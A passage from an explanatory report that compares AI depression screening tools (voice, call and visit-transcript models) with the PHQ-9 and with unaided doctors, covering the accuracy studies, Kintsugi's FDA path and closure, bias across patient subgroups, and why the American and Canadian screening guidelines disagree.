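The pooled r was 0.605 (95% interval 0.498 to 0.693). This is roughly equivalent to 80% recall and 80% specificity, which would give an r of 0.61. The interval corresponds to about 74% to 85% on both measures. The PHQ-9, which has 85% recall and 85% specificity when checked against an interview, would have an r of 0.69.

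The share of depressed people in these samples ran from 9% to 78%. A model with 80% recall and 80% specificity would have a precision of 28% at the lowest share and 93% at the highest. The selection rules probably also raised the reported scores, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the model with the highest F1 for each dataset and dropped studies published before 2024 that other researchers had rarely cited.

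Models trained on clinicians' diagnoses had a pooled r of 0.688, compared with 0.500 for models trained on self-report. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer clinical labels, which may well be more accurate. But studies that use clinical labels may also recruit more clearly ill patients, who are easier to detect, and a comparison between studies cannot separate the two explanations.

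Generative models have the weakest pooled evidence. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found 66 studies, of which 37 used invented patients or simulations and only 7 collected data prospectively. Eight studies gave enough information to pool recall and specificity, and the pool combined depression with anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide risk because there were too few studies of any one condition.

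| Model | Pooled recall | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 38% to 97% | 2% to 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 13% to 97% | 0% to 100% |
| GPT-3 | 61% | 33% to 82% | 10% to 96% |

The confidence interval is for the average over studies like these, while the prediction interval is for the result of the next single study. A prediction interval from 2% to 100% rules out almost nothing. GPT-4's pooled specificity was 77%, with a prediction interval from 10% to 99%. All three models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has replaced it several times since, so these figures are little help in predicting what a current model would score.

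Liu and colleagues' pooled rates for wearables were higher than any of these, but most of the studies they combined used the same 55 people.

### The Kintsugi voice study

Kintsugi, a start-up in Berkeley, California, built software that screens for depression using the sound of a voice, not the words. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's output with the PHQ-9. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it.

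The team recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram between February 2021 and July 2022. For $5, participants filled in the PHQ-9 online and answered the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 failed an eligibility check. Another 6,574, or 31% of those eligible, sent invalid audio, and a clinic would get no result for patients like them. The team trained the software on 10,442 of the remaining 14,898 people and validated it on the other 4,456.

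The software gives each recording a score from 0 to 1 and has three possible outputs:

- above 0.5631, "Signs of Depression Detected"
- below 0.4449, "Signs of Depression Not Detected"
- in between, "Further Evaluation Recommended"

About 20% of people (920) received the middle output, and Mazur and colleagues calculated the error rates on the other 3,536. Recall was 71.3% (95% interval 69.0% to 73.5%), specificity 73.5% (71.5% to 75.5%), precision 69.3% and negative predictive value 75.3%. These rates correspond to about 1,150 people correctly flagged, 463 missed, 510 false alarms and 1,413 correctly cleared.

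About 46% of those 3,536 people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this raises precision, and suggest that depressed people may be more eager to join a depression study. At 10% prevalence, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 23%.

A clinic also has to decide what to do with the 920 people in the middle. The next table assumes that 45% of them scored 10 or more, the same share as in the whole sample.

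| What the clinic does with the middle group | Recall | Specificity | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, as the study did | 71% | 74% | 23% |
| Treats them as flagged | 77% | 58% | 17% |
| Treats them as not flagged | 57% | 79% | 23% |

A clinic that acted on every "Further Evaluation Recommended" result would follow up all 920, which gives the 58% specificity in the middle row. The software Kintsugi later released also excludes uncertain results when calculating recall and specificity, and it lets the user set what fraction of results to leave undecided. A larger fraction will usually make both rates look better.

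Annals of Family Medicine, which published the study, included discussion questions for readers. Several concern who chose to take part, where the team set the cut points, how it handled the middle group, and why validation on part of the original sample differs from validation on a new population.

### Kintsugi's interview-based trial and its closure

The study's other weakness was that its labels came from a questionnaire. To replace them with clinicians' diagnoses, Kintsugi registered a trial of its software in up to 1,000 English-speaking American adults. Clinicians would make the diagnoses using the structured interview for the DSM-5 (SCID-5), according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*. Syfrah (2025), another copy of the registry entry, gives 27 March 2025 as the start date and 1 November 2025 as the planned end.

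The company needed the trial to seek De Novo clearance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) route for new kinds of medical device with no approved predecessor. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides on the FDA's website, lists four one-hour meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025. They covered what should count as the truth, how the trial should run and how low the error rates' confidence limits could go. The slides mention a lower limit of 75% for both recall and specificity, with 35% of patients left undecided, but do not report the trial's results.

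If a tool performed exactly at that limit on 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, and gave no result for 35% of each group, it would find 49 cases, miss 16 and raise 146 false alarms. Another 350 people would have no result, 35 of them depressed. Kintsugi argued that this would be a public health win, since fewer than 4% of primary care visits include screening and a usable result for 65% would be a 15-fold increase. That comparison assumes that the software would run at every visit, and it counts incorrect results as well as correct ones.

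Kintsugi announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business, according to AI Directory. Hart, in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, attributes the closure to its failure to secure clearance in time. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed its De Novo request, although the slides mention a submission. In its closing letter, Kintsugi blamed timing, luck and a distressed market, and said it would release its models and methods openly. Anyone can now test the software, but these documents give no published recall or specificity measured against a diagnostic interview.

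The FDA has not settled how it will treat AI depression tools. In *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, published on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised over 1,200 devices that use AI and counts none of them as a mental health product. The FDA's own list, however, includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the list as of 4 September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. This claim is narrower than the FDA's, because a classifier that scores voices is not generative AI.

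In January 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on software that supports clinical decisions and on general wellness products. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) describes the revisions as more measured than some had expected. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to gather views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper sets no requirements, so a company building a generative depression screener does not yet know what evidence the agency will want.

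### Telephone calls with patients

Two studies used phone calls with patients in the health system instead of recordings that volunteers made for the purpose. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) had the stronger label, a SCID diagnosis. It compared a speech model with that diagnosis on 550 recorded interviews with 267 people who were in, or had recently left, one of ten German inpatient clinics. In 28% of the recordings, the patient had major depression at the time. The model used only how people spoke, and the team tested it on speakers it had not trained on.

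The speech model had a recall of 70% and a specificity of 62%. At those rates it caught about 107 depressed recordings, missed 47 and raised 150 false alarms, a precision of 42%. PHQ-9 scores from the same interviews allow a rare direct comparison. Balanced accuracy was 66% for the speech model and 73% for the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off. Two scales that clinicians fill in scored 73% and 74%. Models that combined speech with a scale reached 73% to 76%, so speech added little to the scales.

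The PHQ-9's 73% is well below the 85% in the pooled studies. Everyone in the German sample had major depression or had recently had it, and telling who has recovered is harder than finding depression in a general practice. The gap between the speech and questionnaire scores is therefore more informative here than either score alone.

The second study is larger and closer to routine business. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,007 calls in which case managers talked with members of the American insurer Highmark Health about their care. Highmark recorded the calls between 2019 and 2023. The case managers asked the PHQ-9 questions during the calls, and staff at Ellipsis Health, which made the model, masked those passages with white noise and cut them from the transcripts. The model then estimated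 each member's PHQ-8 score from voice and words together. Some of the authors worked for Ellipsis Health and others for Highmark.

The team refined the model on 1,336 calls and tested it on the other 671. Ellipsis Health did not receive the scores for the test calls until it had submitted its predictions. On these calls, the AUROC was 0.81 at a cut-off of 10, and the average error was 4 points on the 24-point scale. Recall and specificity were both 72% at the threshold where they are equal.

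In the test group, 379 members (56%) scored 10 or more, so the rates correspond to about 273 cases found, 106 missed and 82 false alarms. Precision was 77%, but it would be 22% at 10% prevalence. The equal-error threshold came from the test group's own ROC curve, and with a threshold fixed beforehand, sensitivity and specificity would probably have differed from each other. The AUROC should be fairly stable with 671 calls.

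In 561 of the 671 test calls, the case manager was a mental health professional, so the sample was not typical of primary care. On the other 110 calls, the model's estimates were further off, by 4.4 points on average. Part of the model used the case manager's words, and case managers may talk differently for the rest of a call after hearing a member describe bad weeks. The team also reports that errors in separating the speakers affected the removal of the questionnaire. Either problem could have leaked information about the questionnaire answers to the model.

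Karlin and colleagues tested the label itself. Therapists who knew neither score listened to the 42 calls for which the model's estimate and the questionnaire differed by at least two severity categories. Their ratings agreed with the model's category twice as often as with the questionnaire's. Perhaps some members, like the retired teacher, had understated their symptoms on the questionnaire. But the therapists and the model judged the same conversations, with the questionnaire removed, so some agreement between them was likely even where the questionnaire was right.

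### Recorded visits to the doctor

The 1,108 primary care visits that Chen and colleagues used are the closest match to the setting in which a clinic would screen. Patients came for many different reasons, and 253 of them scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The team compared GPT-OSS, which had seen no labelled examples, with three models trained on the visits. The specificities below are calculated from the paper's reported recall and balanced accuracy.

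| Model | AUROC | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.77 | 74% | 67% | 40% |
| Word categories | 0.74 | 68% | 70% | 45% |
| Sentence meanings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.74 | 73% | 67% | 42% |
| Long-text model (ModernBERT) | 0.66 | 76% | 55% | 35% |

Counting words in categories did nearly as well as a language model with 120 billion parameters. For GPT-OSS, the rates correspond to this table:

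| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 under 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 187 | 283 | 470 |
| **Not flagged** | 66 | 572 | 638 |
| **Total** | 253 | 855 | 1,108 |

The tool's accuracy is 759 / 1,108, or about 69%. Calling every patient healthy would be 77% accurate but would find none of the 253 cases. For a doctor who counts one case as worth 9 false alarms, the tool does slightly worse than assessing everyone. Its net benefit is 187 − 283/9 = 156 cases, compared with 253 − 855/9 = 158 for assessing all 1,108 patients. The tool is the better choice only for a doctor whose threshold probability, the chance of depression at which they would assess a patient, is between about 10% and 40%.

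Even these results are slightly inflated. For GPT-OSS, the team chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the same 1,108 visits it used to report recall and precision. For the trained models, it chose a threshold in each of five test groups, and recall still had a standard deviation of 14 to 18 percentage points across the groups.

The recordings, which are at least 20 years old, may have lowered the models' scores. The automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 45% when checked against 92 manual ones, though the team thinks this figure is too high because the manual transcripts contain placeholders and notes. Modern audio and transcription might well improve the scores.

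It is less certain what the models detected. Given only the words of the doctor and other staff, GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.74, the same as with only the patient's words. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors unconsciously adapt their language to depressed patients, but some doctors may simply have been discussing depression with patients they already knew had it. The team kept every visit with usable audio and a valid PHQ-9, so the 253 may include patients already in treatment, whom screening is not meant to find.

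The team also tested detection early in the visit, since an alert is more useful while the patient is still in the room. From the patient's first 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, GPT-OSS reached an AUROC of 0.68, which is better than chance but well below the 0.77 for the whole visit.

Side by side, the four studies differ much less than their published precision suggests.

| Study | Label | Share positive | Recall | Specificity | Precision in the study | Precision at 10% prevalence |
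|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur and colleagues, volunteers | PHQ-9 | 46% | 71% | 74% | 69% | 23% |
| Karlin and colleagues, insurer calls | PHQ-8 | 56% | 72% | 72% | 77% | 22% |
| Bauer and colleagues, patients in or after treatment | Interview | 28% | 70% | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, primary care visits | PHQ-9 | 23% | 74% | 67% | 40% | 20% |

### Compared with the PHQ-9 and with unaided doctors

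Chen and colleagues compared their results with *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009), a meta-analysis of how well doctors recognise depression without a test. Doctors had a recall of about 50% and a precision of 42% where 21.9% of patients were depressed, which implies a specificity of about 81%. GPT-OSS had nearly the same precision and much higher recall, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it could flag patients whom doctors miss.

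Much of the extra recall in this comparison comes from flagging more people. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.77 means GPT-OSS would find about 58% of the positive patients at the doctors' specificity, a gain of 8 percentage points instead of 24. The study also did not record which patients the doctors had recognised. If the doctors already knew about most of the 187, the software would add little.

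The labels differ as well. Chen and colleagues consider the 23% in their sample consistent with the 21.9% in the meta-analysis, but their figure is the share of patients who scored 10 or more on a questionnaire. With the PHQ-9's pooled error rates, if 23% of patients screened positive, about 11% would have depression, the same as in the Canadian forecast.

The table compares the tools more fairly by using the same clinic for each tool and counting actual cases of depression. The clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed. The GPT-OSS row is an estimate that assumes the model's errors are unrelated to the PHQ-9's.

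| | Cases found | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at 10 or more | 85 | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| Doctors without a test | 50 | 50 | 175 | 22% |
| German speech model | 70 | 30 | 341 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS on visit transcripts | 68 | 32 | 353 | 16% |

The rows come from different patients, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The PHQ-9's lead over the AI tools is larger than that, and the one study that tested both on the same people found a gap in the same direction. On present evidence, the AI tools find more cases than unaided doctors but raise about twice as many false alarms, and the PHQ-9 does better than either on both measures. The AI tools' remaining advantage is that patients don't have to do anything, which matters most where nobody is handing out questionnaires.

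### One threshold for unequal groups

Overall rates can hide large differences between groups of patients. Mazur and colleagues applied the same thresholds to everyone and reported the results by group.

| Group | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74% | 69% |
| Men | 59% | 84% |
| Under 60 | 72% | 72% |
| 60 or over | 63% | 87% |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80% | 69% |
| Black or African American | 72% | 76% |
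| White | 71% | 73% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67% | 78% |

The intervals for the ethnic groups are wide and mostly overlap, but those for women and men do not overlap. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them depressed, the tool would miss 26 cases and raise 280 false alarms. Among 1,000 men, also with 100 depressed, it would miss 41 cases and raise 145 false alarms.

Recall and specificity add up to 143% in both sexes, so the software seems to distinguish depressed from healthy people about equally well in men and women. Men score lower overall, whether depressed or healthy, so fewer of them reach the shared threshold. Mazur and colleagues note that men made up only 27% of the training data, and that a model may wrongly link a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression because depression is less common in men. A lower threshold for men would probably close most of the gap in recall. If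 scores follow bell curves, a threshold that finds 74% of depressed men would have a specificity of about 72%.

A depression tool with the same recall and specificity for two groups has lower precision in the group where depression is less common. If 10% of the women in a clinic and 5% of the men are depressed, and the tool has 74% recall and 72% specificity for both, then 23% of the women it flags are depressed but only 12% of the men it flags are. To equalise precision, the clinic would generally have to accept different recall or specificity for men and women.

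Clinics also have no standard correction they could apply to every tool. The Kintsugi software missed more men, while the DAIC-WOZ model that Weber and colleagues tested missed nearly all the depressed women. Kintsugi's threshold was too strict for older people, but in the German study the results were similar for patients aged 60 or over (88% recall, 50% specificity) and those aged 18 to 29 (92% and 48%). Developers have to measure the rates for each group. Karlin and colleagues seem to have done so, but they give the same AUROC (0.81) and recall (72%) for all 11 subgroups of the test calls, even the smallest, which had 51 people. Other measures in the same tables vary from group to group, so these entries may just repeat the overall result.

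*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared two language models on DAIC-WOZ transcripts. GPT-4o-mini, shown one labelled example, had 74% recall among men and 81% among women. Its balanced accuracy implies a specificity of 64% among men and 77% among women, so it did worse for men on both rates. Moving the men's threshold would improve one rate and worsen the other, so only a model that recognises depression in men better could close this gap.

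The second model, Mental-RoBERTa, detected 71% of the depressed white participants, 46% of the depressed African American participants and none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. Three people are too few to conclude much about Hispanic patients in general, but the result shows that a model can have a respectable overall score and still miss every depressed person in a small group.

Junias and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. The first concentrated training on whichever group the model was doing worst on. Recall rose to 88% for Hispanic participants and 74% for African American participants, but fell to 63% for white participants. Precision for Hispanic participants was 24%.

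The second method penalised the model for any difference in error between groups. Recall was 98% to 100% in all three groups, so the team's fairness score, which compares only recall, was almost perfect. However, the balanced accuracies imply a specificity of about 15% in each group, meaning the model achieved this equally high recall by flagging about 85% of healthy people as depressed.

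## What happens after a patient is flagged

Flagging 85% of healthy people, as Junias and colleagues' second method did, would hardly matter if flags were free, but somebody has to assess every flagged patient. The number of assessments a clinic carries out for each case it finds follows directly from precision:

assessments per case found = people flagged / true positives = 1 / precision

In the Canadian forecast for 100 patients, the PHQ-9 flags 22 people and finds 9 cases, which is 2.4 assessments per case. GPT-OSS, the language model that Chen and colleagues tested on clinic visits, would need about 6 assessments per case where 10% of patients are depressed. If an assessment lasts half an hour, a practice that screens 1,000 such patients would need 110 hours to assess the 220 people the PHQ-9 flags and about 210 hours to assess the 421 GPT-OSS flags. It would also find 17 fewer cases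 with GPT-OSS.

The number of assessments needed to find each case rises further when a practice excludes patients already known to have depression. Thombs, Markham and colleagues (2021), in *Does depression screening in primary care improve mental health outcomes?*, estimated screening results for a practice where about 5% of the remaining patients are depressed. Shaughnessy (2022), in *Universal Depression Screening in Primary Care*, rounds their estimate to 18 of every 100 screened patients scoring 10 or more, of whom only 4 have depression, which means 4.5 assessments per case.

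These figures assume that someone follows up every flag. Between 2006 and 2013, a British payment scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework rewarded general practices for depression screening. According to Thombs and colleagues, practices screened almost 1,000 patients for each new diagnosis. By Shaughnessy's numbers, a questionnaire should detect about 40 undiagnosed cases among 1,000 patients. Errors in the questions cannot explain a gap that wide. Probably either most of the depressed patients dropped out between the questions and the diagnosis, or the practices asked the questions half-heartedly.

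### What a false alarm costs

The warehouse worker with the bad back misses a morning's work for his assessment and may spend the two weeks before it wondering what the doctor heard in his voice. The outcome could be worse if no psychologist is available, because a hurried GP might accept the flag without checking it and prescribe an antidepressant.

Thombs and colleagues call this misdiagnosis. In overdiagnosis, by contrast, the patient may well meet the diagnostic criteria on the day of the interview, but the symptoms would have passed anyway. A study would count that patient as a true positive, so even a test with perfect precision can cause overdiagnosis.

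Unnecessary treatment carries some risk. In the evidence the USPSTF reviewed on adults up to 65, 0.7% of people taking newer antidepressants attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of people taking a placebo. That is about 4 more people per 1,000 treated. A depressed patient accepts this risk for a better chance of recovery, but the warehouse worker would take it for no benefit. Psychotherapy looks safer, since patients who received it were no more likely to get worse than those who didn't.

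Low-cost follow-up can also do harm. The USPSTF describes a trial of 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, indicated a raised risk of suicide. A low-intensity online course in coping skills increased the rate of suicide attempts by 29% compared with usual care (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64%). Care management, in which staff kept in touch with patients, made no clear difference. A company that automatically enrolls flagged patients in a course therefore needs to test the course as well as the screening tool.

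All of this evidence is about treatment, and there is almost none about false alarms themselves. None of the three trials behind the Canadian recommendation reported false-positive results, overdiagnosis or stigma. *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), the journal version of the American statement, rates the direct evidence on the harms of screening as inadequate. One screening trial, of 462 women who had recently given birth, looked for harms and reported no adverse events.

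The American panel reasons that questionnaires are nearly harmless and talking therapy is not invasive, so screening followed by talking therapy does at most small harm, and that drug treatment probably does at most moderate harm. The Canadian panel reasons from the PHQ-9's error rates that screening will cause unnecessary assessments, which will take clinicians away from patients already known to be ill. Neither panel has measured what happens to someone like the warehouse worker.

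### Two tests in a row

A clinic can reduce its assessments by giving flagged patients a second test first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, and the first test has 90% recall and 70% specificity. It flags 360 people, of whom 90 are depressed and 270 are not. Those 360 then take a second test with 85% recall and 85% specificity, which flags about 77 of the depressed patients and about 40 of the others. The clinic then assesses 117 people to find 77 cases, or about 1.5 assessments per case. The two tests together miss 23 of the 100 depressed patients.

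The second test does well because 25% of the people who take it are depressed, compared with 10% of the original group. Two formulas give the rates for the pair:

combined recall = recall of first test × recall of second test = 0.90 × 0.85 = 77%

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity of first) × (1 − specificity of second) = 1 − 0.30 × 0.15 = 95.5%

Both formulas assume that the tests make independent errors, meaning that a healthy person wrongly flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other healthy person to be wrongly flagged by the second.

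The errors of paired tests are seldom independent. Many clinics ask the two PHQ-2 questions first and give the full PHQ-9 to anyone who scores 2 or more. In *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9*, Levis, Sun and colleagues (2020) pooled the records of 10,627 people from 44 studies that used semistructured interviews. On its own, the PHQ-2 had 91% recall and 67% specificity, and the PHQ-9 had 86% recall and 85% specificity. If their errors were independent, the pair would have 78% recall and 95% specificity, but the team found 82% recall and 87% specificity.

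| Strategy for 1,000 patients, 100 depressed | People who take the second test | People assessed | Cases found | Missed cases | False alarms | Assessments per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test with 85% recall and specificity | none | 220 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 2.6 |
| Two tests with independent errors | 360 | 117 | 77 | 23 | 40 | 1.5 |
| PHQ-2, then PHQ-9 | 388 | 199 | 82 | 18 | 117 | 2.4 |

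Giving the PHQ-2 before the PHQ-9 hardly reduces false alarms because its two questions are also the first two questions of the PHQ-9. Answers about mood and interest that raise the PHQ-2 score add the same points to the PHQ-9 score. In the pooled studies, 57% of people could stop after two questions, but the share needing an assessment fell only from 25% to 23%.

AI software may not be a better first stage, because most of it learned from PHQ-9 scores, even though it analyses a voice or a transcript instead of a form. At Chen and colleagues' rates, GPT-OSS flags 74% of patients who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and 33% of the rest. If its flag carries no information about depression beyond the PHQ-9 result, it would send about 420 of the 1,000 patients to fill in the form, and 163 of them would score 10 or more. Of those 163, 63 would be depressed, a precision of 39%, the same as for giving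 everyone the form. Using the software first would spare 580 people a questionnaire but miss 22 cases that giving everyone the form would catch. To do better, the software would have to detect something about depression that the questionnaire misses.

The assessment that follows a flag can also be wrong. If GPs assessed the 220 people flagged by the PHQ-9 and were no more accurate than GPs working without any test (50% recall, 81% specificity), they would diagnose about 43 of the 85 depressed patients and wrongly diagnose 25 of the other 135. GPs who know the score and have time to ask about it probably do better. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, the meta-analysis that produced those rates, also found that GPs were more accurate when they could judge patients over 3 to 12 months instead of at a single visit, and it recommends reassessing people who might be depressed.

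### What a missed case costs

The retired teacher's depression might also have gone unrecognised without the software, so the software should be compared with what her doctor would have noticed unaided. Across the 41 studies in the meta-analysis, which covered 50,371 patients, GPs identified 47% of people with depression and recorded it in the notes of about a third.

The harm of a missed case therefore depends on what the doctor does with a negative result. If doctors keep using their own judgement, the test can only add to the cases they find. If they stop looking after a low score, the test replaces their judgement. The table shows both extremes for 100 depressed patients, assuming that doctors recognise half of them and that the doctors' misses are unrelated to the test's.

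| Test | Cases found by doctor alone | By doctor and test together | By test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (85% recall) | 50 | 93 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS on visits (68% recall) | 50 | 84 | 68 |
| A test with 40% recall | 50 | 70 | 40 |

Full reassurance would lead doctors to miss 8 cases with the PHQ-9 and 16 with GPT-OSS. Under full reassurance, a test with lower recall than the doctor's own would leave patients worse off than no test. That would be true of the DAIC-WOZ model that missed 6 of 7 depressed women, if its recall were similar in a clinic. The middle column is also too optimistic, because some patients hide their mood from everybody. For example, the teacher misleads both the doctor and the software by saying she is fine.

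Estimates of the harm to missed patients are weak. The USPSTF notes that untreated major depression can interfere with daily life and has been linked to heart disease and earlier death. But the people whom doctors miss tend to be less ill. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)*, an English study, cites a World Health Organization study in 15 cities, in which patients with unrecognised depression had milder symptoms at the start and no worse outcomes later than recognised patients. Because patients were not randomly assigned to be recognised or missed, the milder illness of the missed group could be hiding a benefit that treatment would have brought. CAIRO also cites later research suggesting that a significant minority of people who might benefit from treatment remain undetected. Delay could be serious for the teacher, who has trouble getting through the day, but it may do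 little harm to many others.

### When AI writes the symptoms down

Even when a symptom reaches the medical record, a doctor may not act on it. AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, make it possible to test this on a large scale. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 annual check-ups at two health systems in Massachusetts. An AI scribe wrote the note in a quarter of them, and a human scribe in another quarter. The other two groups had no scribe; one was from the same period and the other from the year before. The team matched the groups on age, sex, race and previous depression, and used GPT-4o to rate the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10.

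| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for negative emotions such as low mood and anxiety | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Depression code recorded at the visit | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Antidepressant prescribed | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Referral for mental health care | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Any of these three responses | 14% | 17% | 17% |

The AI notes contained more symptoms on all six dimensions the team rated. Length alone does not explain this, since the human scribes wrote longer notes. Yet after adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds that a doctor responded in any way were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with none (95% interval 5% to 28%). Most of the difference was in diagnostic codes, because prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly.

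Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software takes over the writing, as pilots lose proficiency with an autopilot. Differences between the groups could also explain the result. Despite the matching, fewer patients in the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years (17% against 20%), and a previous diagnosis was by far the strongest predictor of a response. The team adjusted for this but had no data on the doctors, and those who adopt scribes early may differ from the rest. The study cannot show that scribes cause doctors to overlook depression, but it gives a reason to doubt that an extra line in the record will prompt anyone to act.

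Only 5% of patients at these check-ups scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 22% in the Canadian forecast, so a practice that screens at annual visits may have far fewer flagged patients to follow up than forecast.

### Why the American and Canadian panels disagree

In June 2023 the USPSTF gave depression screening for adults a B grade, concluding with moderate certainty that it has a moderate net benefit. In October 2025 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care issued a strong recommendation against screening adults with questionnaires, based on evidence it rated very low in certainty. The panels agree on how accurate the PHQ-9 is and cite the same pooled rates.

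They disagree mostly about which trials to count as evidence. The American panel included 17 trials with 18,437 participants, but only four had an unscreened control group. In the other 13, researchers screened everyone but gave the results only to one group's clinicians. Pooling eight trials, the panel found that screening programmes lowered the odds of depression about six months later by 40%, but average symptom scores did not clearly improve.

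The Canadians wanted to isolate the effect of screening, so they accepted only trials in which both groups had the same access to follow-up and treatment. They told reviewers of the guideline that they excluded one trial because only the screened group was offered a particular treatment, another because it was not randomised, and a third because the doctors of the unscreened group also asked a screening question. The three remaining trials involved American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis and new mothers in Hong Kong. Stevermer and Cronk (2026) write in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?* that, of these, the USPSTF used only the Hong Kong trial because it considered the other two groups too unlike ordinary primary care patients. Stevermer was a USPSTF member at the time of writing.

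Thombs and colleagues had earlier collected five trials that compared screened with unscreened people, including the three that the Canadians used.

| Trial | People randomised | Result for the screened group |
|---|---|---|
| Family practice patients, United States, 1999 | 969 | Risk of depression 21% lower, but the interval runs from 43% lower to 11% higher |
| New mothers, Hong Kong, 2011 | 462 | Depression symptoms 0.35 standard deviations lower; general mental health not clearly better |
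| Osteoarthritis patients, United Kingdom, 2017 | 44 practices | Depression symptoms 0.22 standard deviations higher at six months |
| Military personnel, United Kingdom, 2017 | 434 platoons | No clear difference |
| Heart patients, United States, 2020 | 1,001 | No difference at 18 months |

All of these trials have weaknesses as tests of screening in general practice. The 1999 trial included patients whose depression doctors already knew about, and researchers followed up only 218 of the 969 for the depression outcome. In the osteoarthritis trial, the harmful result was no longer statistically significant after researchers accounted for the grouping of patients by practice. Only the Hong Kong trial had a clearly favourable result, and Thombs and colleagues distrust it. Its researchers had registered general mental health as the main outcome and depression symptoms as a secondary one, but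 swapped them in the published paper. The gain for each extra woman who received counselling was also six to seven times the gain from similar counselling in other trials.

The American estimate also seems too large to be explained by flagging alone. If 10 of 100 unscreened patients are depressed after six months, a 40% reduction in the odds means about 6 in a screened group, or nearly 4 fewer. Screening would newly identify perhaps 4 to 8 depressed patients, depending on how many had recovered in the meantime, so roughly half of them or more would have to recover because they were flagged. Treatment does not work that well. In the USPSTF's evidence, the antidepressant fluoxetine raised the odds of remission by 46%, which would raise a recovery rate from 40% to 49%. Some of the benefit probably came from the care managers and other support that most of the screening programmes included, or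 from better care for patients whom doctors already knew were depressed.

Supporters can accept this and still recommend screening, because the USPSTF calls for screening together with staff who diagnose and treat. The American College of Preventive Medicine's *Depression Position Statement* (2026) endorses the recommendation and adds that every primary care practice should have systems for accurate diagnosis, referral and treatment. But a practice that buys flagging software and hires nobody is not running the kind of programme most of the American trials tested. For that practice, the relevant question is the Canadian one, whether screening helps when care stays the same.

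The panels also differ on cost. The USPSTF does not consider it, while the Canadian panel lets it affect the strength of a recommendation but not whether the recommendation is for or against a service. This explains why the Canadian panel could recommend strongly against screening on very uncertain evidence. It had moderate certainty from one trial and very low certainty from the other two, but it judged that the demands on an overstretched health service were certain and the benefits unproven. Stevermer and Cronk misread "strong" as a sign of high confidence that screening has little effect.

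The Canadian method also leaves out underdiagnosis. A reviewer from the Public Health Agency of Canada pointed out that the draft discussed overdiagnosis but not underdiagnosis. The panel replied that its working group had not voted to include underdiagnosis among the outcomes used to make the recommendation, and that its review had found no studies of it.

### Why better accuracy would not end the dispute

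Among 1,000 patients with no known depression, 50 of whom are depressed, the PHQ-9 detects about 42, and a perfect detector would find all 50. It would also eliminate false alarms, which would address much of the Canadian concern about resources. But the health gain for each case found would stay the same, and if that gain is near zero, finding about 8 more cases would add almost no health benefit.

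That gain is hard to measure because screening changes the care of so few people. Suppose half of the 42 patients start psychotherapy and improve by 0.42 standard deviations, the average for primary care patients in the trials the USPSTF reviewed. Using the standard deviation of scores among depressed people in the pooled PHQ-9 records, that is about 2.5 points each. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the improvement is 0.05 points, or about 0.01 standard deviations. The interval in the heart trial ran from 0.15 standard deviations better to 0.10 worse, so a trial of that size could not distinguish real help for 21 people in every 1,000 from no help at all.

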